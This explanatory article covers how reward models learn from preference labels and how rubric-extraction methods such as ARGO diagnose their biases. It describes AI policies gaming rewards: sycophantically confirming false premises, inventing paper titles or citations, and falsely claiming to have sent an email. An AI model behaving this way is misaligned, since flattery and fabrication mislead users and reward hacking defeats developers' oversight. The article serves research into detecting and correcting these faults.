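# Using interpretable rubrics to design new training objectives for reward models

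## Reward models, preference labels and rubrics

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good the answer is. AI companies use reward models to train the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that earn a high reward. The language model being trained is called the policy. The policy tends to produce whatever the reward model favours, and people can't tell what that is from a single number.

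Researchers have therefore begun to describe reward models' preferences as rubrics, which are lists of criteria in plain language. A rubric may show that a reward model rewards flattery. It is less clear how a developer should act on this finding, and in particular whether they can use it to change the training objective, which is the quantity that training maximises or minimises, including any penalties and constraints.

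Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three-stage recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as its main example. Developers first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. Next, they fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers, which covered 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Then they trained the language model against that reward model on another 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, and automatic checks of mathematics and code supply part of the reward, but developers still turn comparisons into a score in the same way.

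### From labels to a score

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, users vote between answers from two models. An AI model can also supply the labels, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits that model's blind spots.

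To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that answer A beats answer B to the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability.

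Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all labelled pairs, the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. The reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the language model's last internal state into one number.

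Suppose now that labellers see many pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not, and that the two are otherwise equal. They choose the agreeable answer in 60% of the pairs. Write d for the reward gap in favour of agreement. The average loss is then −0.6 log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−d), and it reaches its minimum where sigmoid(d) = 0.6, that is, at

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

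Here the reward model has correctly learned the labellers' mild preference for agreement, which it adds to the reward as a fixed bonus. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of that bonus more precise.

The 60% figure is made up but plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in HH-RLHF validated the user. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was chosen about 59% of the time. But real pairs differ in many ways besides agreement, so this number does not isolate a preference for agreement as the worked example does.

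### Training a policy on the score

The policy does not simply maximise the reward. Left free to do so, it could drift into strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes, and E is the average over both. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions lie apart: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference does. A large β keeps the policy near its start and a small β gives it more room to chase reward. (Some papers put 1/β in the same place, and their β then runs the other way.)

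For an idealised policy, the exact solution to this problem multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 58. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The KL penalty does not specifically prevent it, because it penalises a move towards honesty as much as an equally large move towards flattery.

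Developers can also use a reward model to choose answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N optimizes the reward more strongly, much as a smaller β does. Researchers often use best-of-N as a low-compute stand-in for reinforcement learning.

Pressure of either kind can lead to reward hacking, earning high reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues describe it with two functions, the true objective that developers care about and the proxy that they can compute. Early in training, the two usually rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. Surface features dominate the scores of these answers, and the proxy keeps rising while the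 true objective falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### What a label leaves out

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. Hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that the model presents as fact. Both also have causes other than the reward. A policy may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that Anthropic's Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. But a reward that reliably favored accuracy would discourage both, and rewards fitted to preference labels often do not.

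A preference label records which answer the labeller chose, but not why. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, therefore calls preference feedback "a very sparse signal". A labeller may pick an agreeable answer because it is correct, because it is kind, or because the labeller shares the user's mistake, and all three choices have the same effect on the loss. Preference labels can encourage hallucination in a similar way. A labeller who cannot check a citation may well choose an answer that names a source over one that admits doubt. The reward model then learns to reward confidence, which is easier to detect in a text than truth. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, some at or near the top of a public ranking, on wrong answers with and without a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five scored the wrong answers higher without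 the hedge.

### Rubrics, items and judges

A rubric supplies some of the reasons that a preference label omits. The word comes from education, where a rubric tells examiners what to give marks for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a rubric for language models to state its criteria in natural language, organise them, split them into independent units, and make each unit checkable. Each of these units is a rubric item. An item may ask for a grade on a scale ("how clear is the answer?") or for a yes or no ("does the answer state the maximum dose?"). A judge usually does the scoring. It is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, often with the rubric in its prompt.

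If every item gets a score, a weighted sum turns the rubric into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. Item j has a weight w_j and a score c_j, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

Their weights are 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which they phrase positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). On a medical question with one item of each type, a complete answer that contains a false claim fails only the pitfall item and scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. A sound but brief answer that fails the important and optional items scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Anyone who reads the rubric can see why the answer with the false claim scores higher. Raising the pitfall weight to 1.5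 reverses the order, with 0.57 for the answer with the false claim and 0.71 for the brief one. A conventional reward model gives only a single score, with no item weights to inspect or change.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Policies trained on this rating did best overall, ahead of those trained on the explicit weighted sum, but the rating is less transparent because it doesn't show how much weight the judge gave each criterion. The weighted sum also inherits every error the judge makes, since c_j records only whether the judge thought the answer met the criterion.

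When a rubric is used as the reward, as above, editing its text directly changes the training objective. A rubric can also describe a conventional reward model, as do the ones that Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered from reward models at OpenAI in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. Editing such a description does not change the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether training on an edited version would give a better policy.

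### Ordinary repair, and why it may reproduce the flaw

When developers find a flaw in a reward model, they usually collect new labels or filter the old ones, then fit the same loss again. This can work, though the data it requires are hard to get. If responses with a wrongly rewarded feature win only 50% of otherwise equal pairs in the new data, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

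Collecting more labels from the same kind of people under the same instructions leaves the gap at 0.41, because the new labelers will have the same taste. Even if a developer doubles the dataset with perfectly even-handed labels, agreement still wins 55% of the time overall, and the gap falls only to 0.20. Averaging the scores of several reward models, a common defence against reward hacking, does not help either, because they are all trained on the same labels.

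Labellers may also be unable to see the flaw. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to a user's misconception, one persuasively endorsing it and the other correcting it with an explanation. The workers, who had no internet access or other means of checking facts, tended to prefer the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More labels of this sort would be least useful on the questions where a user most needs correcting. The researchers had selected the endorsements for persuasiveness, so the test is harder than everyday labelling, though perhaps no harder than judging the output of a well-optimised policy.

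A developer who filters out pairs in which the agreeable answer won will also discard many in which the user was right. In HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger margin for the agreeable answer on valid factual claims (14.5 percentage points) than on invalid moral and interpersonal ones (3.4 points). Filtering can also overcorrect. Older reward models favoured long answers, and developers curated their datasets to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models now penalise length so much that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

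### Where a diagnosis can change the objective

The alternative is to build the diagnosis into the objective itself. There are roughly five places to do it.

1. The reward model's training pairs and its loss. A developer can write counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ in one attribute while the rest stays as fixed as possible, and can label them by rule. If only agreement with a false claim separates the answers, the label at last says why one of them won. A further term in the loss can penalise the reward model for reacting to an attribute that should not matter.

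2. The features that the reward model may use. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 named features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and predicted the human choices from those features alone. They reached 71.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, against about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. On this dataset, then, restricting a reward to features with names costs little accuracy, and a developer can delete a feature or set its weight by hand. Features overlap, however, and a deleted one may survive through its neighbours.

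3. The reward model's internal representation. A probe is a small classifier or direction that reads a concept from a model's internal activations. If a probe finds the direction that stands for length, say, a developer can remove that direction before the model computes its score.

4. The reward on its way to the policy. The reward model stays as it is, and the developer subtracts a penalty, adds another signal or imposes a limit. *IR³* (2026), for instance, proposes a ceiling on the part of the reward that comes from hacking, with a penalty that tightens whenever the policy exceeds it. Changes here can also do harm. On April 25, 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that by OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The update had added a reward from users' thumbs-up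 and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the company concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

5. The wording of a rubric that serves as the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on pairs of rubrics that either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps the stressed versions gave a rate of inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points higher. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but it came from wording alone.

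Changing the pairs, the features or the representation produces a different reward model, and researchers have to train a policy against it to learn its effect. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to select answers by best-of-N, the selected answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When Claude 2 was trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, it repeated such mistakes more often as training went on. The two tests started from different language models and used different prompts, so they do not show why the results differed, but neither result could have been inferred from the reward model's scores alone.

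## Reading a reward model's preferences as a rubric: OpenAI's ARGO

Developers need to know what a reward model rewards before they can correct it. In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for finding this out, called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). They search for the rubric that brings a judge's choices closest to the reward model's, then read that rubric as a description of what the reward model has learned.

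A judge with a hand-written rubric is easy to inspect, but its designers have usually checked it against only a small set of human preferences. A reward model may have learned from millions of them. If a rubric could make the judge reproduce the reward model's choices, the rubric would describe part of what the reward model learned from those preferences.

### How the search works

The reward model and the judge receive the same prompt and the same two answers. On the reward model's side, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability, so that a lead of 1.39 for answer A means a probability of 0.8 that A is the better one. The judge is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it gives a verdict, and its prompt contains the rubric. Its weights never change, so only the wording of the rubric can bring its probabilities closer to the reward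 model's. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

E[KL(P_RM(A preferred to B) ‖ P_judge(A preferred to B, given the rubric))],

where E is the average over prompts and pairs of answers. Here the KL divergence measures how far apart two verdicts on the same pair are. If the reward model gives A a probability of p and the judge gives it q, the pair contributes

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

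With p at 0.8 and q at 0.6, this comes to 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. A perfect match contributes nothing, and a judge with no preference (q = 0.5) contributes 0.19. A judge that slightly favors the wrong answer (q = 0.4) contributes 0.33, but one that favors the right answer far too strongly (q = 0.99) contributes 0.43. The objective therefore depends on how strongly the judge prefers an answer as well as on which one it prefers. The accuracy figures that Sodhi and colleagues report measure only how often the judge and the reward model choose the same answer, so they would count the judge with q = 0.99 as correct and the one with q = 0.4 as wrong.

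ARGO searches for rubrics using reinforcement learning. It trains a second language model to write them, separate from the policy that a developer would later train against the reward model. Each round has four steps. First, the rubric writer drafts a batch of candidates. It can choose any criteria relevant to the task, and a draft typically contains criteria with descriptions and a scoring scheme. Second, the judge applies each draft to the training pairs, and ARGO gives the draft a single score based on how well the judge agrees with the reward model. Third, a reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce drafts that score well. Finally, ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked and what did not.

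As the rubric writer trained, agreement on held-out pairs rose for both the best rubric and the average of the top 50.

### Two groups of labellers

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One was trained on data from Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other on data from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The resulting rubrics differ most in how they treat specific details, missing information and the user's own opinion.

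| | Population A's reward model | Population B's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Specific details | Values code, lists and names, even with minor inaccuracies | Penalises invented details; a minimal refusal beats a made-up account |
| Missing information | Penalises a refusal to guess when the user hints at speculation | Prefers one targeted question to a half-answer based on a guess |
| The user's view | Takes the user's premise as valid and favours a confident tone that confirms it | Penalises validation that does not fit the context |
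| Unrequested extras | Values relevant suggestions | Penalises menus of options and tips that overshadow the request |

Population B's rubric also penalises false claims of tool use, such as when the model says it sent an email but didn't.

The hallucination diagnosis is based mainly on the first row. Population A's rubric places relevance and concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, and its entry on deliverables reads "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues infer that such a reward could push a policy to confidently produce exactly what the user requested and to hallucinate in ways only a careful reader would notice. Suppose a user asks for five papers on a topic and the policy can name only three real ones. Under this rubric, it may get a higher reward for inventing two titles than for stating that it has only three.

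The diagnosis of sycophancy rests on the third row. Rewarding a response for accepting the user's premise and confirming it in a confident tone rewards agreement even when the premise is false. Sodhi and colleagues call this "mild sycophancy" and warn that optimisation could amplify it, as in the GPT-4o episode. Both diagnoses are predictions about how a policy would behave, and the researchers did not report training a policy against either reward model to test whether it would flatter or hallucinate more.

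The text of the rubrics also supports the diagnosis of sycophancy better than that of hallucination. The order of the categories is weak evidence that the reward model encourages hallucination, because one of Population B's rubrics from the middle of training has a similar order, with a weight of 30% for task fulfilment and only 20% for accuracy. If that order were a sign of the problem, Population B's reward model would have it too. The explicit tolerance of inaccuracies is stronger evidence, as is the contrast with Population B's penalty for invented details. The lines about the user's premise are more direct still, since they come close to a definition of sycophancy.

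The third test of ARGO used a reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons of how web pages looked. Sodhi and colleagues took pairs of pages with the same content but different designs and used ARGO to search for a rubric that matched the reward model's choices. The rubric put the most weight on content quality, layout and typography, and less on usability and whether the page worked reliably. In one example, the reward model preferred the page with the better layout even though it had broken buttons. The raters had compared the pages on aesthetics, so arguably the reward model had learned its task well and the fault lay in using aesthetic judgments to measure overall quality. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a second reward model or another evaluation that specifically measures function, which would repair the training objective without changing the original reward model.

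### How much of the reward model the rubric captures

For Population A, rubrics that ARGO fitted to the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics fitted to the users' original preference labels reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model probably smooths over noise in the labels, which leaves a cleaner signal for a rubric to capture.

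The earlier example of labellers who choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time shows how this could happen. A judge with the rubric "prefer the more agreeable answer" will match only 60% of their labels. But a reward model trained on those labels learns a small bonus for agreement, which decides every one of these pairs, so the same judge will match 100% of the reward model's choices. The rubric therefore describes the reward model rather than the labellers. A line such as "takes the user's premise as valid" may look like a firm rule when the labellers had only a slight preference.

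The comparison between 76% and 64% is hard to interpret because Sodhi and colleagues don't say how they measured accuracy for the second group of rubrics. In their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, but they may have scored this group against the users' labels instead. If so, noise in those labels would lower the score of even a perfect rubric. If they used the reward model's preferences, it is not very surprising that rubrics fitted to the reward model predict it better than rubrics fitted to something else.

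With an accuracy of 76%, the judge still disagrees with the reward model on about a quarter of comparisons. Some of these may be near-ties, which would hardly matter. For example, if the reward model gives A a probability of 0.52 and the judge gives it 0.48, the KL divergence is only 0.003, but the pair counts as a full error. Others could be pairs on which the reward model has a strong preference that the rubric doesn't describe, and these would matter a great deal to a developer looking for hidden flaws. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

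It is also unclear how much of the 76% is due to the rubric. Random guessing would score 50%, but a capable judge with no rubric would probably score higher, because it can already predict reasonably well what people like in an answer. Sodhi and colleagues give no score for their judge without a rubric. Evaluations of two earlier methods include this comparison, and their results suggest that it matters.

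### Starting from preference data instead

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for the rubric behind a set of preference labels without using a reward model. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model gives feedback on answers according to a list of written principles, the constitution. The inverse method starts from the feedback and tries to recover a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce it.

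Their algorithm shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs, and the algorithm counts how often the principle selects the chosen answer, selects the rejected one, or is irrelevant. The principles with the best record make up the constitution. This method therefore assembles a rubric from separately tested items, whereas ARGO trains a model to write whole rubrics.

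On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as with an ordinary instruction to choose the best output. The model already shared most of the labellers' preferences, so the constitution made little difference. Findeis and colleagues then reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. On 324 test pairs with reversed labels, agreement rose from 34% without the constitution to 61% with it. In a smaller version of this test, they gave GPT-4o's constitutions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, which did no better than chance. The constitutions were the same, so GPT-3.5-Turbo failed because it couldn't follow them well enough. An agreement score therefore depends on both the rubric and the judge, and ARGO's 76% might be higher or lower with another judge.

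*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, Auto-Rubric, which needs only 70 labelled pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes a rubric and a judge uses it to choose between the two answers. If the judge picks the wrong one, the language model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. The method then represents each resulting criterion as a vector and builds a varied subset by repeatedly adding the criterion that most increases the volume the vectors span, which favours new ideas over paraphrases. It stops at around 60 criteria, when further ones are mostly redundant, and sorts the selected criteria under five headings.

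With these rubrics, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a judge or reward model picks the better answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. But Qwen3-8B had already scored 74.4% without a rubric, and on the original RewardBench the rubrics raised its score only from 92.9% to 93.5%. Most of the judge's accuracy therefore came from what it already knew. These benchmarks measure agreement with curated labels rather than with a particular reward model, so the results do not carry over directly to ARGO, but they show why a figure such as 76% should be compared with the judge's score without a rubric.

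Xie and colleagues derived one set of rubrics from human labels and another from GPT-4 labels. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the two sets averaged 84.6% and 84.4% over four benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, which it may be. It also means that predictive accuracy cannot be used to decide which set more accurately describes what makes an answer good. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method, since several different constitutions may explain a dataset equally well.

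Xie and colleagues also used their rubrics to train a policy. They had a judge label pairs of answers using the rubrics, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's style-corrected win rate against a fixed baseline model rose from 42.8% to 57.0%. A policy trained on labels from a Skywork reward model reached 50.3%. The 42.8% and 50.3% figures come from another group's paper, so the conditions may not match exactly. Still, the result is some evidence that a rubric recovered from preference data can train a better policy. The researchers did not edit the rubrics, so the experiment did not test whether a developer can remove an unwanted preference.

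### Predicting a reward model and explaining it

A rubric predicts a reward model if a judge using the rubric makes the same choices as the reward model. It explains the reward model if the features it names are the ones that raise and lower the reward. ARGO's objective measures only prediction, but a developer who wants to change the reward needs an explanation.

A rubric can predict a reward model's choices without describing what the model rewards. Suppose that a reward model always prefers the answer that cites a source, whether or not the answer is true, and that in 80% of the available pairs the answer with the citation is also the more accurate one. A judge with the rubric "prefer the more accurate answer" will then agree with the reward model 80% of the time, slightly better than ARGO's result for Population A. A developer who trusted this rubric would conclude that the reward model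 rewards accuracy. But a policy trained against that reward model would learn to add citations, including invented ones, and the rubric would stop predicting the reward model's choices. Held-out pairs would not reveal the mistake, because they come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same correlation.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the reward by changing the feature and seeing whether the reward changes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, ran this test on GPT-4o's explanations of another reward model's choices. About 75% of the time, the explanations pointed to the answer the reward model preferred, but only 36% of them passed when the researchers both added the named feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. Sodhi and colleagues have not published a test of this kind for ARGO's rubrics.

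The published evidence is also for whole rubrics rather than individual items. ARGO scores a rubric by its total agreement, so an item that doesn't raise agreement can remain as long as it doesn't lower it. The language model that writes the rubric presumably has a prior about what rubrics contain, and might well include an item on safety or clarity whether or not the reward model favors it. Either of two simple checks would show whether the line about accepting the user's premise improves the prediction at all, though neither would establish what causes the reward to change. The first, used by Findeis and colleagues, is to measure how often each principle applies and how often it is right when it does. On data from Chatbot Arena, for example, a preference for "a definitive stance without nuance" was relevant to 11% of pairs and pointed to the chosen answer in 57% of those. The second, proposed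 by Xie and colleagues, is to delete one criterion at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.

The judge may also fill gaps in the rubric with its own preferences. This became more of a concern as ARGO's training went on. During the first 200 steps, Population B's rubrics relied on gates, which are rules that override the rest of the score. For instance, an answer with an invented reference could score at most 3 overall. The judge could easily misapply such rules. Between steps 200 and 599, the rubrics mostly used percentage weights. After step 600, they dropped most of the gates and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement with the reward model improved at each stage.

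The simpler rubrics predict better, but they contain less of the information a developer would need. For example, when one answer is more accurate and the other is more directly useful, a late rubric doesn't quantify how the reward model weighs accuracy against usefulness. The judge has to apply its own trade-off, which may be similar to the reward model's but not identical.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how judges behave when a rubric does not determine a winner. They gave six open models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria, and told them to declare a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The instructions explicitly ruled out weights and majority votes. When the criteria conflicted, the models still chose a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a model made the same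 choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it chose the answer that won on more criteria, as a majority vote would.

Those models ran without step-by-step reasoning, whereas ARGO's judge does reason. With reasoning, the models that Pan and colleagues tested followed the explicit rule almost perfectly. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, judged real answers under criteria with no stated trade-off. In 29.8% of conflicting cases, it gave a verdict without declaring the extra assumption behind it. ARGO's late rubrics leave its judge in a similar position.

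A judge's preferences may also have little to do with the criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to rank eight answers to each of 620 medical questions, including one answer the judge itself had written. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, even though authorship was hidden. The bias appeared both with and without a rubric. If a reward model shares such a bias with the judge, their agreement will be high, but the rubric will not include the reason.

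As Sodhi and colleagues point out, the comparison between the two populations also has a weakness, because the two groups of labellers saw different prompts and answers. If Population B saw many answers with false claims about sent emails and Population A saw almost none, only Population B's rubric would be likely to mention them, even if both reward models penalised such claims equally. Scoring one shared set of pairs with both reward models and fitting a rubric to each set of scores would partly solve this problem, but the reward models would still have been trained on different data.

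So it seems best to treat a line in an ARGO rubric as a hypothesis about the reward model. Such hypotheses are still useful, because a developer who has only scores may not think to test whether the reward model favours answers that accept a false premise. Population A's rubric gives them a specific reason to do so. Sodhi and colleagues see the rubrics partly as a guide to whether a developer should collect new data, retrain the reward model or add another signal before scaling up reinforcement learning.

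### Editing what the rubric describes

A more ambitious use would be to edit the rubric and train a policy on rewards from the judge using the edited version. For example, a developer could delete the line in Population A's rubric about accepting the user's premise, or replace it with one that rewards correcting a false premise. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such edits would remove an unwanted preference and lead to a better policy. They also note that ARGO learns only one rubric per domain, which may be too coarse where good answers to different requests look very different, as with sales reports and legal documents. An edit that improves answers to one kind of request might worsen answers to another.

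The ARGO paper calls for experiments that modify a learned rubric, train a policy against a judge that uses it, and measure both the targeted behaviour and any new failures. These experiments would need a control, because training on an edited rubric also means replacing the reward model with a judge that, for Population A, disagrees with it on about a quarter of pairs. Both the edit and the replacement would change the policy. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train a second policy against the same judge with the unedited rubric. They could then check whether deleting the line about the user's premise makes the first policy less sycophantic than the second.

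## Tracing sycophancy to particular preferences in the training data

Population A's rubric comes close to naming sycophancy, so a developer who reads it knows what to look for. Other values may also encourage sycophancy, even when the rubric doesn't mention agreement. For instance, a judge that rewards courtesy may score an answer higher for not correcting the user's mistake. Researchers have looked for such values in preference labels and trained policies on rubrics that stress one value at a time.

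### What labellers reward

This line of work began with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sharma and colleagues first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often dropped correct answers when the user questioned them. To find out whether human preferences could be a cause, they used their 23 features of HH-RLHF pairs in a logistic regression:

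P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α_1 φ_1 + … + α_23 φ_23).

Here φ_i is +1 if answer A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they do not differ. The weight α_i measures how much the feature matters when the others stay fixed. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

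Since empathy was one of the other features, the result suggests that labellers liked agreement itself, not only the warmth that tends to come with it. This evidence is weakened by errors in GPT-4's ratings of the features. If GPT-4 rated warmth inaccurately, the weight on agreement would include some of the effect of warmth.

The regression also doesn't distinguish agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a false one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction in the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The table gives the margin for agreement in percentage points, which is how often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

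| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well, since the largest margin they report there is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. They suggest that the instructions matter, because a voter on Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they like, while an annotator for Community Alignment may be thinking about values.

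Even if the labels reward agreement only with valid claims, a reward model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it when the user is wrong.

### Finding features without a list

Sharma and colleagues could only detect preferences that they had thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learn the features from the data. They convert each pair of answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the answers' content, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a given pair. This limit makes the network more likely to learn features that correspond to recognisable concepts.

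Each feature is still just a number at this point, so Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask it to describe what distinguishes the answers. They check this description by having a second language model mark which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. If these marks do not correlate significantly with the feature's values, they discard the description. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

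They applied the method to seven public datasets and found that many features that raise an answer's win rate in one dataset lower it in another. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points, which is consistent with the concern that preference labels encourage models to be confidently wrong. The results for warmth are mixed. Among Reddit users, offering anecdotes and encouragement instead of concrete guidance raised the win rate by 10 points. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised it by 12 points, but focusing on emotions and empathy lowered it by 5. Affirmation and good wishes made no difference in HH-RLHF.

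This last result does not necessarily contradict Sharma and colleagues, who used the same dataset, because the method is poorly suited to detecting agreement with the user. The embeddings come from the answers alone, but whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Movva and colleagues also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers. On HH-RLHF, their features achieved only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% on Chatbot Arena. Agreement with the user could well be part of what the features missed.

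A reward model's preferences can also differ from those in its labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) regressed the scores of an open reward model, trained partly on HH-RLHF, on 19 features of the text. Besides helpfulness and harmlessness, the model rewarded positive sentiment and eloquence. When the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model's scores tended to conflict with the human labels more often. At least part of the preference for eloquence came from outside HH-RLHF. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that dataset, gave eloquent text a bonus of 1.40 points, compared with 0.81 afterwards. A developer who examined only the HH-RLHF labels would have missed this earlier source.

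### Rubrics that reward agreement without naming it

All of these studies measure correlations, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues used paired rubrics to test whether rewarding a value causes a policy to become more sycophantic. They took the values from *Values in the Wild*, a taxonomy of values that AI models expressed in 308,210 real conversations, rather than from preference labels. They searched 3,602 labels from the taxonomy for values likely to cause trouble.

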